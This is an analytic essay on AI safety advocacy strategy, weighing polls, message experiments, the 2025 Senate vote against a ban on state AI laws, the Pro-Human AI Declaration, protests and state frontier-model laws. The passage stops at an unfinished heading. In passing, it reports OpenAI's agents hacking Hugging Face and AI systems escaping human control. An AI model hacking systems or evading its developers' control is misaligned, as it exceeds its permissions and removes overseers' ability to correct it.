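The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) prompted respondents much more heavily. In February 2026, the institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters online, in a poll that accompanied its Pro-Human AI Declaration, and presented them with pairs of opposing statements about AI. One pair described overall visions. In the first, AI serves people, humans are in charge, children and privacy are protected, and companies are accountable. In the second, progress is fast, there are few heavy rules, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the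 first by 80% to 10%, with support from 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters.

Each statement combined several ideas, and the choice left out many common views. A voter who wants fast development, strict liability and no new regulator fits neither statement. Respondents also didn't have to consider downsides, such as more expensive services or a smaller lead over China. The margin of error of 4.7 percentage points covers only chance differences in who answered, not these problems. The poll is still decent evidence that few Americans want light regulation when someone describes it plainly, but it can't show that 80% would support a particular bill after hearing from its opponents.

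It is also hard to tell from the poll which concern is strongest, because almost everything in it was popular. Testing chatbots for mental health risks before release had 74% support. Support was 76% for a ban on designing systems to replicate themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction, and 69% for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A campaigner could find a large majority for either a children's bill or a loss-of-control bill.

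### Which messages make people want to act?

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues compared AI concerns by having 1,063 Americans choose between messages about them. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

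Jobs came first and children second, with little difference between the three messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and older people. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't measure how many people each one would move. Even if jobs came first and existential risk came last, both messages could persuade many people to act, or hardly anyone. In the study's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

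A British experiment also ranked extinction last, but jobs did less well. Social Change Lab, a UK group that studies social movements, had proposed message experiments in both countries in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. In March 2026 it published a randomized trial of how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, relationship harms 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test an environmental message, so they might have missed the strongest theme.

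Campaigners disagree about how much it matters how a message is told. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a test of stories written with GPT-4 in 2023, and suggests that vivid stories raise concern, particularly when they show the risk affecting a person. Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style. One of their weakest messages was a very short story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It lowered the average for the mental health theme. Each theme had only three sentences, so a single one could change its score a lot.

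A longer argument may work better on people who are already interested. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. The event included a two-sided conversation and questions. The median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. However, these people had chosen to attend and were already worried, and no comparison group heard a different talk. It is also unclear whether the increase lasted.

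A message that does badly with the general public can still persuade a few legislators, so an advocate may not need to win over most voters with it. According to thezvi, Representative Greg Casar came to take existential risk seriously by reading the same book. After Coxon resigned, about six members of Congress came with questions to a meeting that Soares had arranged with just one.

Few experiments directly compare messages for AI policy, and both of these predate the Hugging Face hack. Neither isolates company power, which matters most to AI populists. The closest theme, inequality, did poorly overall in the American test but appealed most to people aged 25 to 34.

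### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the AI ethics camp's argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. The first premise is that such talk has certain effects, such as more hype and investment or more prominence for technology executives. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms.

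The paper questions whether warnings about AI attracted investment, since ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Even if warnings did attract money to AI, that wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with biased software. But the paper accepts that some distraction is possible when people talk only about abstract future systems and explicitly play down current harms.

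Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect of AI news on individuals in three online experiments in 2024. The experiments included 10,800 people, about 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

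The table gives the main effects of the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many comparisons. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
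| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

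The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study that concern rose. This supports the view in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that one worry about AI generally doesn't displace another. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read.

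The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second such fall would have cast serious doubt on the paper's conclusion, but the third study found a small rise. The coefficient and unadjusted p-value for that rise imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 on the ten-point scale, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

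A rating question may also be a poor way to detect distraction. Someone who has just read about extinction might not think about biased hiring software for the rest of the day, yet rate it as serious when a survey brings it up. Researchers could instead ask people to name AI's dangers unprompted, or give them money to divide between causes. Hoes and Gilardi measured whether people signed a petition for responsible AI, but the results in their main text are all ratings.

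A survey of individuals also can't show what happens in institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open questions about who sets the agenda, where funding goes and what regulators look at. A foundation that spends a million dollars on preventing loss of control can't spend the same million on auditing welfare software, even if its staff care about both. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

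For the broad strategy, the more important question is whether campaigns about children and jobs crowd out concern about extinction, as its critics fear. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate risks, but in their main text they don't estimate how those headlines changed concern about existential risks. Their finding that existential warnings do not distract from immediate harms therefore answers AI ethics researchers, but it offers little reassurance to an AI safety advocate about to spend a year on a chatbot bill.

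### Does joining issues win support?

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concerns about AI will merge the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into "the environment". They call this a heuristic and warn that a campaign could end with age limits or symbolic bans. Parents and workers who worry about AI may support different bills even if both groups want action.

Climate policy offers a better test of bundling. In *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US* (2020), Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes showed Americans hypothetical policy packages with randomly varied contents, which let them estimate how much each component raised or lowered support for a package. Adding affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee increased support for climate action.

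This suggests that a broader package can be more popular than a narrow one, at least in surveys. But the minimum wage and job guarantees are mostly Democratic causes in the United States, and average support can rise while Republican support falls. An AI bill that needs votes from both parties might do better with a children's measure than with a jobs program. Respondents also hadn't seen months of advertising against the packages, and a broader bill gives opponents more provisions to attack.

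A comparable AI experiment would show some voters a bill that requires developers to report loss-of-control incidents. Others would see the same requirement combined with safety tests for children's chatbots, or with help for workers who lose their jobs. The researchers could then remove the reporting requirement from the combined bills and see whether support fell. If voters liked the children's bill just as much without the reporting requirement, their support would give legislators no reason to keep it.

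## What have broad coalitions and narrow campaigns achieved?

Real campaigns are a better guide to what each strategy can win than survey experiments, which leave out lobbyists, deadlines and party leaders. But their results are harder to interpret, because nobody can rerun a vote without one of the groups that took part, and every group has a reason to exaggerate its role in a victory.

### The 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws

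AI safety advocates won their biggest shared victory in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. When Congress overrides state laws, which is called preemption, it usually replaces them with federal rules. This ban would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years without any federal rules to replace them.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed a ban on state AI regulation in 2024. House Republicans added it to President Trump's large bill of tax breaks and spending cuts, and Senator Ted Cruz championed it in the Senate. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so Republicans didn't need Democratic votes. But everything in such a bill has to concern the budget, so the sponsors tied the ban to money. Only states that backed off from regulating AI would have received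 subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

Opposition to the moratorium on state AI enforcement grew through June, mostly for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Many state officials wanted to defend laws they already had. In Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, says her state had just passed legislation to protect children from AI and that its legislature wouldn't meet again for two years. Parents whose children had died because of online harms also appealed to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to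 kill himself.

The ban still looked likely to pass. On Sunday, June 29, its most outspoken Republican critic, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, made a deal with Cruz. The ban would last five years instead of ten, and it would exempt laws on child safety and laws against copying a performer's voice, which matter a great deal to Nashville's music industry. Blackburn also thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

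The deal lasted about a day. On Sunday night LawAI, a legal research group that works on AI risk, wrote an analysis suggesting that the new text might not do what Blackburn wanted. Critics said that despite the exemptions, states could still lose the power to enforce a law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. On Monday a range of advocacy groups told Senate leaders about the analysis.

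That same morning Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, asked Steve Bannon for an hour of his show to attack the ban. Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* that, according to Davis, 3,000 people then contacted their senators 9,000 times. Davis also urged Trump's staff to keep the president out of it. At 8 p.m. Blackburn announced that she was leaving the deal, and an hour later she and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the ban altogether. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul joined the Democrats, which split the Senate 50 to 50. Then Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, also backed the amendment. The remaining Republicans waited for Trump to defend the ban, but he said nothing, and soon after 4 a.m. almost all of them, including Cruz, voted against it.

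Four Republicans had put the ban in danger, and the rest gave up once it was going to lose, so the final count makes the opposition look much stronger than it was. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, Mowshowitz accepts policy analyst Neil Chilson's account that the lopsided vote was a way for senators to save face. Only Thom Tillis, who opposed the whole budget bill, voted to keep the ban.

Several groups can reasonably claim credit for the result. Republican staffers, lobbyists and Jason Van Beek, the chief government affairs officer of the Future of Life Institute, credited Bannon and Davis. Blackburn's office disputes that Bannon persuaded her. She said in a statement, quoted in Hendrix (2025), *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, that the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". LawAI's analysis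 addressed that worry and Bannon's audience gave her political cover to act on it, and both may have been necessary.

Neither would have achieved much without an existing movement. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, writing in Compact, traces the opposition to people who were already fighting social media, smartphones and online pornography. They had won dozens of state laws and a Supreme Court ruling that allowed age checks on pornography sites. Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) adds that many conservatives had distrusted technology companies since the pandemic, when they believed social media platforms were suppressing speech. AI safety groups couldn't have built any of this in a month. Mowshowitz recalls that hardly anyone in the fight mentioned catastrophic risk, though the podcaster Joe Rogan did.

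This was a success for the broad strategy, but a lucky one. Transformer thinks the ban would have passed if it had covered only laws on extreme risks. This is a guess, but the Sunday deal supports it. Blackburn had accepted a version that appeared to protect children and musicians while still discouraging states from regulating the most capable AI models. If Cruz had offered her exemptions without loopholes, she might have kept the deal, and the children's groups would have had much less reason to fight it.

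It is also unclear how much the ban would have changed. Nguyen puts the fund that states stood to lose at $500 million, an average of $10 million each. California could easily have gone without its share, but a poor rural state might have accepted the ban, especially if its broadband subsidies were at stake. The industry tried again that December with a defense bill, and Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that this attempt appeared to have failed too.

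### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

An alliance can oppose one clause of a budget bill without agreeing on a wider program. The Future of Life Institute wrote such a program for a similar group and published it in March 2026 as the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

About 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel in January to work on the declaration. Nguyen reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that the meeting was so secret that participants didn't know who else was coming until they entered the room. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, and progressives who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry because one of its directors, Emilia Javorsky, had seen corporate interests dominate other meetings. At least 94% of those present approved each position in the declaration.

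The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles, although Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives the number as 34. Many concern fights over digital life, including emotional manipulation of children, privacy, monopolies, and labels on AI-generated content. A few address loss of control, including bans on superintelligence and on systems that resist shutdown. These bans did well in the institute's poll. The ban on superintelligence would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

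*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 908 people and 313 organizations as signatories on its website, including Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' union, told Nguyen that her members could put only so much pressure on lawmakers by themselves, and that lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, religious organizations and a few political opponents joined in.

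However, signing commits a group to little. Signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles, so a union can sign because it is worried about jobs and do nothing about superintelligence. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labor group, attached a statement listing eight policies on topics such as collective bargaining, copyright and workplace rules, but the statement doesn't mention superintelligence or shutdown. The Future of Life Institute had also mistakenly listed the AFL-CIO itself, the largest American federation of unions, as a signatory.

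The declaration has not led to any law so far, but it received a good deal of publicity. The institute was spending up to $8 million on advertisements in five states, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Five days after publishing the declaration, the institute announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it to train crisis counselors and create a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This may well help some children, but it doesn't address any of the risk pathways, and the talks had presumably begun before the declaration was published.

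The federal bill closest to the superintelligence clause is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced on September 23 and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the House the next day. Sanders had spoken on September 15 at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers would have to stop work on advanced systems until the department had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that these are generally systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and that people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Both versions remained in committee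 in November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

The declaration probably doesn't deserve the credit for this bill. Casar had been persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which is almost entirely about extinction. The bill's ban is also permanent, while the declaration's would end once scientists and the public were satisfied. Some of the bill's early supporters work at AI companies and made the extinction argument directly. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said that the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity."

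The institute had already gathered much of the same coalition without a long list of principles. Its Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, contained only one demand, the prohibition that later became a clause of the declaration. Bannon, Rice and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed that too, along with AI researchers, faith leaders and actors. So a group can have narrow demands and a broad membership. If the single demand could already attract Bannon and Rice, the other 32 principles mostly helped to recruit organizations such as unions, which need something for their own members.

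### Two marches

On February 28, 2026, the campaign groups PauseAI and Pull the Plug held a joint march in London. About 300 people came, making it PauseAI's largest protest until then, and the organizers called it a major step forward. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people in one small Pennsylvania town signed a petition against a data center and stopped the project. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, so the two numbers aren't really comparable. The more useful difference is that the Pennsylvanians were trying to change one decision that local officials were about to make, while the London marchers had no such decision to affect.

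Phil Hazelden complained about the speeches at the march. Two groups can agree on a route and a date without settling which danger matters most, but speeches are difficult to share because each speaker seems to speak for everyone present. Someone who came because of extinction risk adds to the apparent support for every other demand made from the stage, and someone who came because of jobs adds to that for a pause.

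The San Francisco protest of March 21 avoided this by making a single demand, a conditional pause, in which AI companies would agree to stop if their rivals did too. About 200 people attended. Crowd counts are too rough, and the cities too different, for the difference of 100 people to mean anything. A single demand makes success easier to recognize, because a company can say yes or no to it.

Six months later, people inside the industry were themselves calling for a pause on the most advanced development. The protesters can't take much credit, because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in the meantime, and that is far more likely to have changed executives' minds than a crowd of 200.

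Protests sometimes work indirectly, by drawing attention that other groups can use. Transformer cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactic, and the group said it had failed. But based on its research, Social Change Lab credits the group with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Neither AI march was disruptive or large enough to make a similar effect likely. In the same article, Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade. That campaign took 20 years, from the founding of its committee to the act of 1807, which is too long for anyone who expects transformative AI soon.

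### ControlAI and the British Parliament

Very few people watched ControlAI's own videos, but the group did much better in private meetings. A team of three persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to publicly support its call for regulation. The parliamentarians backed a statement that refers to warnings that AI could cause human extinction. In it, they agree that superintelligent systems would threaten national and global security, and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI.

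The same argument had come last in Social Change Lab's trial with the British public. The parliamentarians heard it under much better conditions, since they could question the person making it and ControlAI asked only for their public support. Politicians also have less reason than most people to feel powerless against a distant danger, because they write laws.

ControlAI can take more credit for the signatures on its statement than anyone can for the Senate vote, because politicians probably wouldn't have signed without hearing from it. It is less clear what the signatures have achieved. The British government controls most of Parliament's timetable, so a hundred supporters spread across the parties can't pass a bill that ministers don't want, and the government's promised AI bill has stalled. In September 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills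 to ban superintelligence in both Britain and the United States. The British bill would have had almost no sympathizers a few years earlier. ControlAI's briefings may have helped to change that, as may the fear of AI systems escaping human control after the summer's incidents.

### Frontier-model laws in three states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. These laws are the best evidence for the narrow strategy because they focus on catastrophic risks.

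In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the state's first attempt at an AI safety law. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against severe harms, have outside auditors check their safety practices every year, and be able to shut a model down. AI companies fought it hard. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, even though the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, two groups from outside AI safety, had both urged him to sign it.

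A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a less demanding bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes two of the risk pathways almost directly: a model that gives expert help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Developers must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. This requirement covers part of the dangerous period before release, which tests designed for children's chatbots miss.

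SB 53's sponsors included Encode, which began as a youth group, and Economic Security California Action, which mainly works on economic policy. These broader groups helped the bill, but it remained about catastrophic risk. Their support probably mattered less than the change in the text from SB 1047, which also had broad support but failed. SB 53 had weaker requirements, and Anthropic, one of the companies it regulates, endorsed it.

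In New York, parents took part more visibly. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That December, while Governor Kathy Hochul was still undecided, more than 150 parents wrote to ask her to sign it without changes. Some of them had lost children after harm involving chatbots or social media. The act is about catastrophes such as mass casualties and has little to do with how teenagers use chatbots, so these parents were using their standing to support a narrow bill about a different risk. Hochul signed it only after negotiating changes. The final version stayed close to California's law and dropped the bill's strongest provision, a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The parents may have made it harder for her to veto the bill, but they couldn't keep the ban in it.

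Illinois has since added a third state law, SB 315. Three states is not many, but California is home to most of the leading American developers, and a company is unlikely to write a separate safety plan for each state. Newsom signed SB 53 in September, less than three months after the Senate removed the ban in July. If signing the bill had put federal money at risk, its opponents would have had a good argument against it. To that extent, the broad coalition against the ban helped make this narrow law possible, even though most of its members had never heard of SB 53.

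### Blocking a law, passing one and reducing a risk

People arguing about strategy often call all of these "wins", although they are very different achievements. The table compares each campaign's range of demands and supporters with the furthest it has got.

| Campaign | Demands | Supporters | Furthest result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposition to the ban on state laws | One: remove the ban | Very broad | Blocked a law |
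| Pro-Human AI Declaration | 33 principles | Very broad | Publicity and a state partnership on children |
| London march | Several | Two groups, about 300 people | Attention |
| ControlAI | One: binding rules for the most powerful AI | Over a hundred parliamentarians | Public commitments |
| Three state laws | Duties for frontier developers | AI safety groups with some outside help | **Laws that address risk pathways** |
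| San Francisco protest | One: a conditional pause | About 200 people | Attention |

A broad coalition has the greatest advantage when it is trying to block a law, because its members only have to agree that the law is bad. Bannon could attack the ban for helping technology companies, a governor for weakening her state, and AI safety groups for protecting dangerous models, while all of them wanted the same vote. Mowshowitz makes a similar point and adds that opponents of a terrible bill can honestly use every good objection to it, including ones that aren't their main concern. The ban's opponents also needed only a few Republicans to change sides.

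To pass a law, a coalition has to agree on a text, and drafting one reveals where its members disagree. Most federal bills also need 60 Senate votes to end debate. The people who defeated the ban had no shared text to replace it, and more than a year later Congress still hadn't passed a general law on AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that supporters of a good bill have to emphasize the real reasons for it while also offering something to people with other concerns. SB 53 and RAISE roughly fit that description. Their supporters came from several movements, but the bills were clearly about catastrophic risk.

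Even a law that addresses the right risk may do little to reduce it. SB 53 makes a developer publish a safety plan and follow it, but it doesn't set a standard for how safe the plan has to be, so a company could comply by honestly describing a weak one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The law is still useful because regulators, journalists and employees can compare what a company promised with what it did, and an early report of a model evading control could lead to stronger rules. But it can't stop anyone from training a dangerous system. The bill that would do that, from Sanders and Casar, has not left committee.

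## How can a broad coalition lose the aim it was built for?

A coalition large enough to pass an AI law may pass one that does nothing to prevent catastrophe. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht argued that organizing the public around AI safety would probably do more harm than good. He thinks AI safety already has broad public sympathy and respected experts, and that a badly run movement could lose both.

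### Leicht's case against a movement

According to Leicht, the arguments about loss of control and misuse are complicated, and years of magazine covers haven't made them a popular cause. Organizers would therefore have to keep their claims simple and recruit through fears about jobs, inequality, the environment and technology companies. The resulting movement would contain people who want very different things.

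Useful AI policy changes quickly. A movement built a few years earlier might have demanded a pause at the level of GPT-4, or rules for every model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Leicht considers both demands basically unworkable by 2025, because the competitiveness of Chinese models and developers' use of computing power keep changing. Sanders and Casar nevertheless put the 10²⁵ figure in their bill a year later. Legislators can partly solve this problem by letting officials update the numbers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act starts at 10²⁶ operations and would let a new Commerce Department official raise that threshold. But officials can't replace one kind of policy with another if the danger shifts to something the law doesn't cover.

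Movements find it hard to change their demands. Members commit to a vague idea and a few specific demands, and they judge success by whether the demands are met. If the leaders switch to something else, members may feel betrayed and split off. Leicht gives the example of the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united people who wanted the same policy for many different reasons, but nobody could redirect them to another cause after they won.

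Progress on AI safety is also hard to see, because nobody can count extinctions that didn't happen. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and show their supporters that it is all the same work. Some apparent victories in AI safety may be harmful, as when a company stops releasing its best models but keeps using them internally. This part of the argument has become a little weaker since 2025, because people can now count incidents like the Hugging Face hack. Mandatory reporting would give them more to count, although a rise in reports could mean either more danger or more honest companies.

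Easier causes can then take over. If leaders can't tell members what to do next about extinction, members can turn to data centers, where they will have plenty of ideas. Leicht expects an "everything bagel of populist commitments". That would also weaken the movement's influence over legislators, who will only do what it asks if they expect its members to reward them. Members who asked for "AI regulation" may reward legislators as much for an age limit as for a rule on dangerous models, and the age limit is much easier to pass.

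Leicht's last worry is that organized support looks manufactured. When 5,000 people call their senators, the senators care less about those 5,000 votes than about the wider public mood the calls seem to reflect. If donors recruited the callers, the calls are much weaker evidence of that mood. He thinks the Senate dropped its proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025 because the opposition was obviously genuine. He reports that officials in the Trump administration already watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the large donors. They might come to dismiss sincere supporters too.

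Leicht predicts that legislators will dismiss real public anger about AI if a donor has paid for some of it, but has no example of this happening. After the events of September 2026, it would be hard to claim that donors had invented the public's fear. The worry applies better to a new group with a grassroots name and one large funder.

His alternative is separate organizations, each representing one group on one issue, such as workers on jobs or artists on copyright. He praises Encode for combining its identity as a youth group with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. A single-issue organization is hard to capture, and if it embarrasses itself, the damage doesn't spread to the AI safety groups. The groups can still work together when a particular fight requires it.

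Keeping the organizations separate prevents AI safety groups from being drawn into other people's causes, but a youth group that works only on abuse material won't ask for tests of whether a model can escape. Somebody else has to put that demand into the bill and persuade the youth group to care about it. If AI safety donors set up the groups, people will again suspect that the support is manufactured. An opponent can also buy off separate organizations more easily, one at a time.

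### What can a small group get on its own?

McCoy told Transformer that Leicht's position was typical of the "anti-politics" of the AI safety community. McCoy thinks persuasion will never outweigh the industry's money and influence unless AI safety advocates ally with groups that have power. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and investors, had reported raising more than $75 million by spring 2026. McCoy also thinks organizers should put the people AI has already hurt at the center, because they will fight the hardest.

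Sherman makes a similar complaint about isolation. "AI safety right now is islands," he told Transformer. "We need an ocean to connect the islands." He wants ordinary people to talk about AI in their own communities, instead of hearing about it from strangers who speak a different language. Existential risk already ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 Seismic poll cited by Transformer. Despite the fear that other causes would crowd it out, Transformer argues that existential risk may need a coalition to get on the agenda at all.

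That is a good answer on public attention, where AI safety has little to lose, but a weaker one on legislation. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk, and a federal deal could override them. McCoy and Sherman show that AI safety advocates need allies, but not that those allies would keep a loss-of-control provision in the final text. If the advocates are too small a group to get Congress's attention, they may also struggle to get attention within their own coalition.

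A small partner's influence inside a coalition depends on what it can supply that the others can't. In the fight over the 2025 ban, for example, LawAI supplied the legal analysis. Such technical and legal knowledge gives a small partner some power, at least while the others are still deciding what to accept.

Allies also help more with some policies than with others. If a good bill already exists and only needs votes, it hardly matters that a supporter's reasons have nothing to do with extinction. But an international limit on computing power is so costly that legislators would probably drop it unless they understood the danger themselves, and supporters who joined because of electricity prices can't explain the danger to them.

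### One word, several meanings

In *Conflationary Alliances*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch describes one way coalitions go wrong. People form an alliance because they care about the same word, but they understand it differently. Many people will fight for "justice", for instance, without agreeing on what is just. He suggests the same may be true of "safety" and "alignment".

Members of such an alliance are under constant pressure both to define the word they share and to keep it vague. Working out exactly what each of them means can help them write a better law, but they may discover that they aren't on the same side, while vagueness lets them keep trusting each other and working together. Critch doesn't consider this a new kind of deception, but he tries to avoid building alliances this way unless he is willing to say openly that the members may mean different things.

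Suppose that parents, civil rights groups and AI safety advocates spend a year demanding "safe AI". A committee offers the AI Safety Act, which requires parental controls and an annual report on bias. Most of the coalition gets what it meant by "safe", and a legislator can truthfully tell reporters that she voted for AI safety. The advocates who meant preventing extinction would have to say in public that the act has nothing to do with safety, which would insult their allies and confuse everyone else. If they had asked a year earlier for a test of whether a model resists shutdown, it would be obvious that the act left it out.

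As a precaution, partners can write down the provisions each of them wants. This takes little effort, but it could drive some members away. A union that is happy to sign a statement about "human control" may not want to sign one about recursive self-improvement.

### Capture

A coalition can agree on exactly what it means and still change its aim later. Capture happens when other aims replace the ones a movement was founded for, and it can happen without anyone planning it or acting dishonestly. For example, a group might have 2,000 members who joined because of extinction risk. It helps to stop a data center, and 20,000 people join, which may make the founders proud. Emails about electricity prices now bring in most of the donations, so the group hires staff who know about electricity. Extinction ranks fifth when the group surveys its members about next year's priorities.

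The founders could protect the aim by keeping control of the board or by writing the purpose into the group's rules. Either choice makes the group less democratic, and new members may reasonably ask why the group relies on their numbers at protests but gives them little say in decisions. A coalition of separate organizations avoids that conflict because the AI safety group keeps its own board and members, but its partners can leave.

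### The separate deal

When one coalition partner makes a separate deal, it gets its demand and leaves, and the others have to continue without it. A legislator who wants to break up a coalition will look for the partner whose demand is easiest for her to grant. Blackburn's short-lived compromise in 2025, with its exemptions for children and musicians, was an attempt at this. In 2026 the White House and members of Congress proposed several more trades of this kind, usually over preemption.

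The Trump administration's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on March 20, 2026, asked Congress to require age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, along with parental controls and features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation. It also asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development or punishing developers when others use their models to break the law, and not to create a new AI regulator. It asked for little on catastrophic risk beyond having national security agencies understand the most capable models and plan for their dangers.

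If parents' groups had accepted the framework, they would have gained national protections and kept the general state laws that protect children, while AI safety groups would probably have lost California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. But *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that many child safety advocates thought the framework didn't go far enough. The administration had also told Congress to avoid "open-ended liability", though bereaved parents want to be able to sue. Members of nine organizations joined the policy council of a new coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future. It planned to spend at least $10 million that year and to defend state protections.

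The parents refused this offer because it was too small, so they might have accepted a better one. The new alliance also gives the parents their own money and leadership, which makes it easier for them to negotiate without AI safety groups.

#### An offer to the AI safety side

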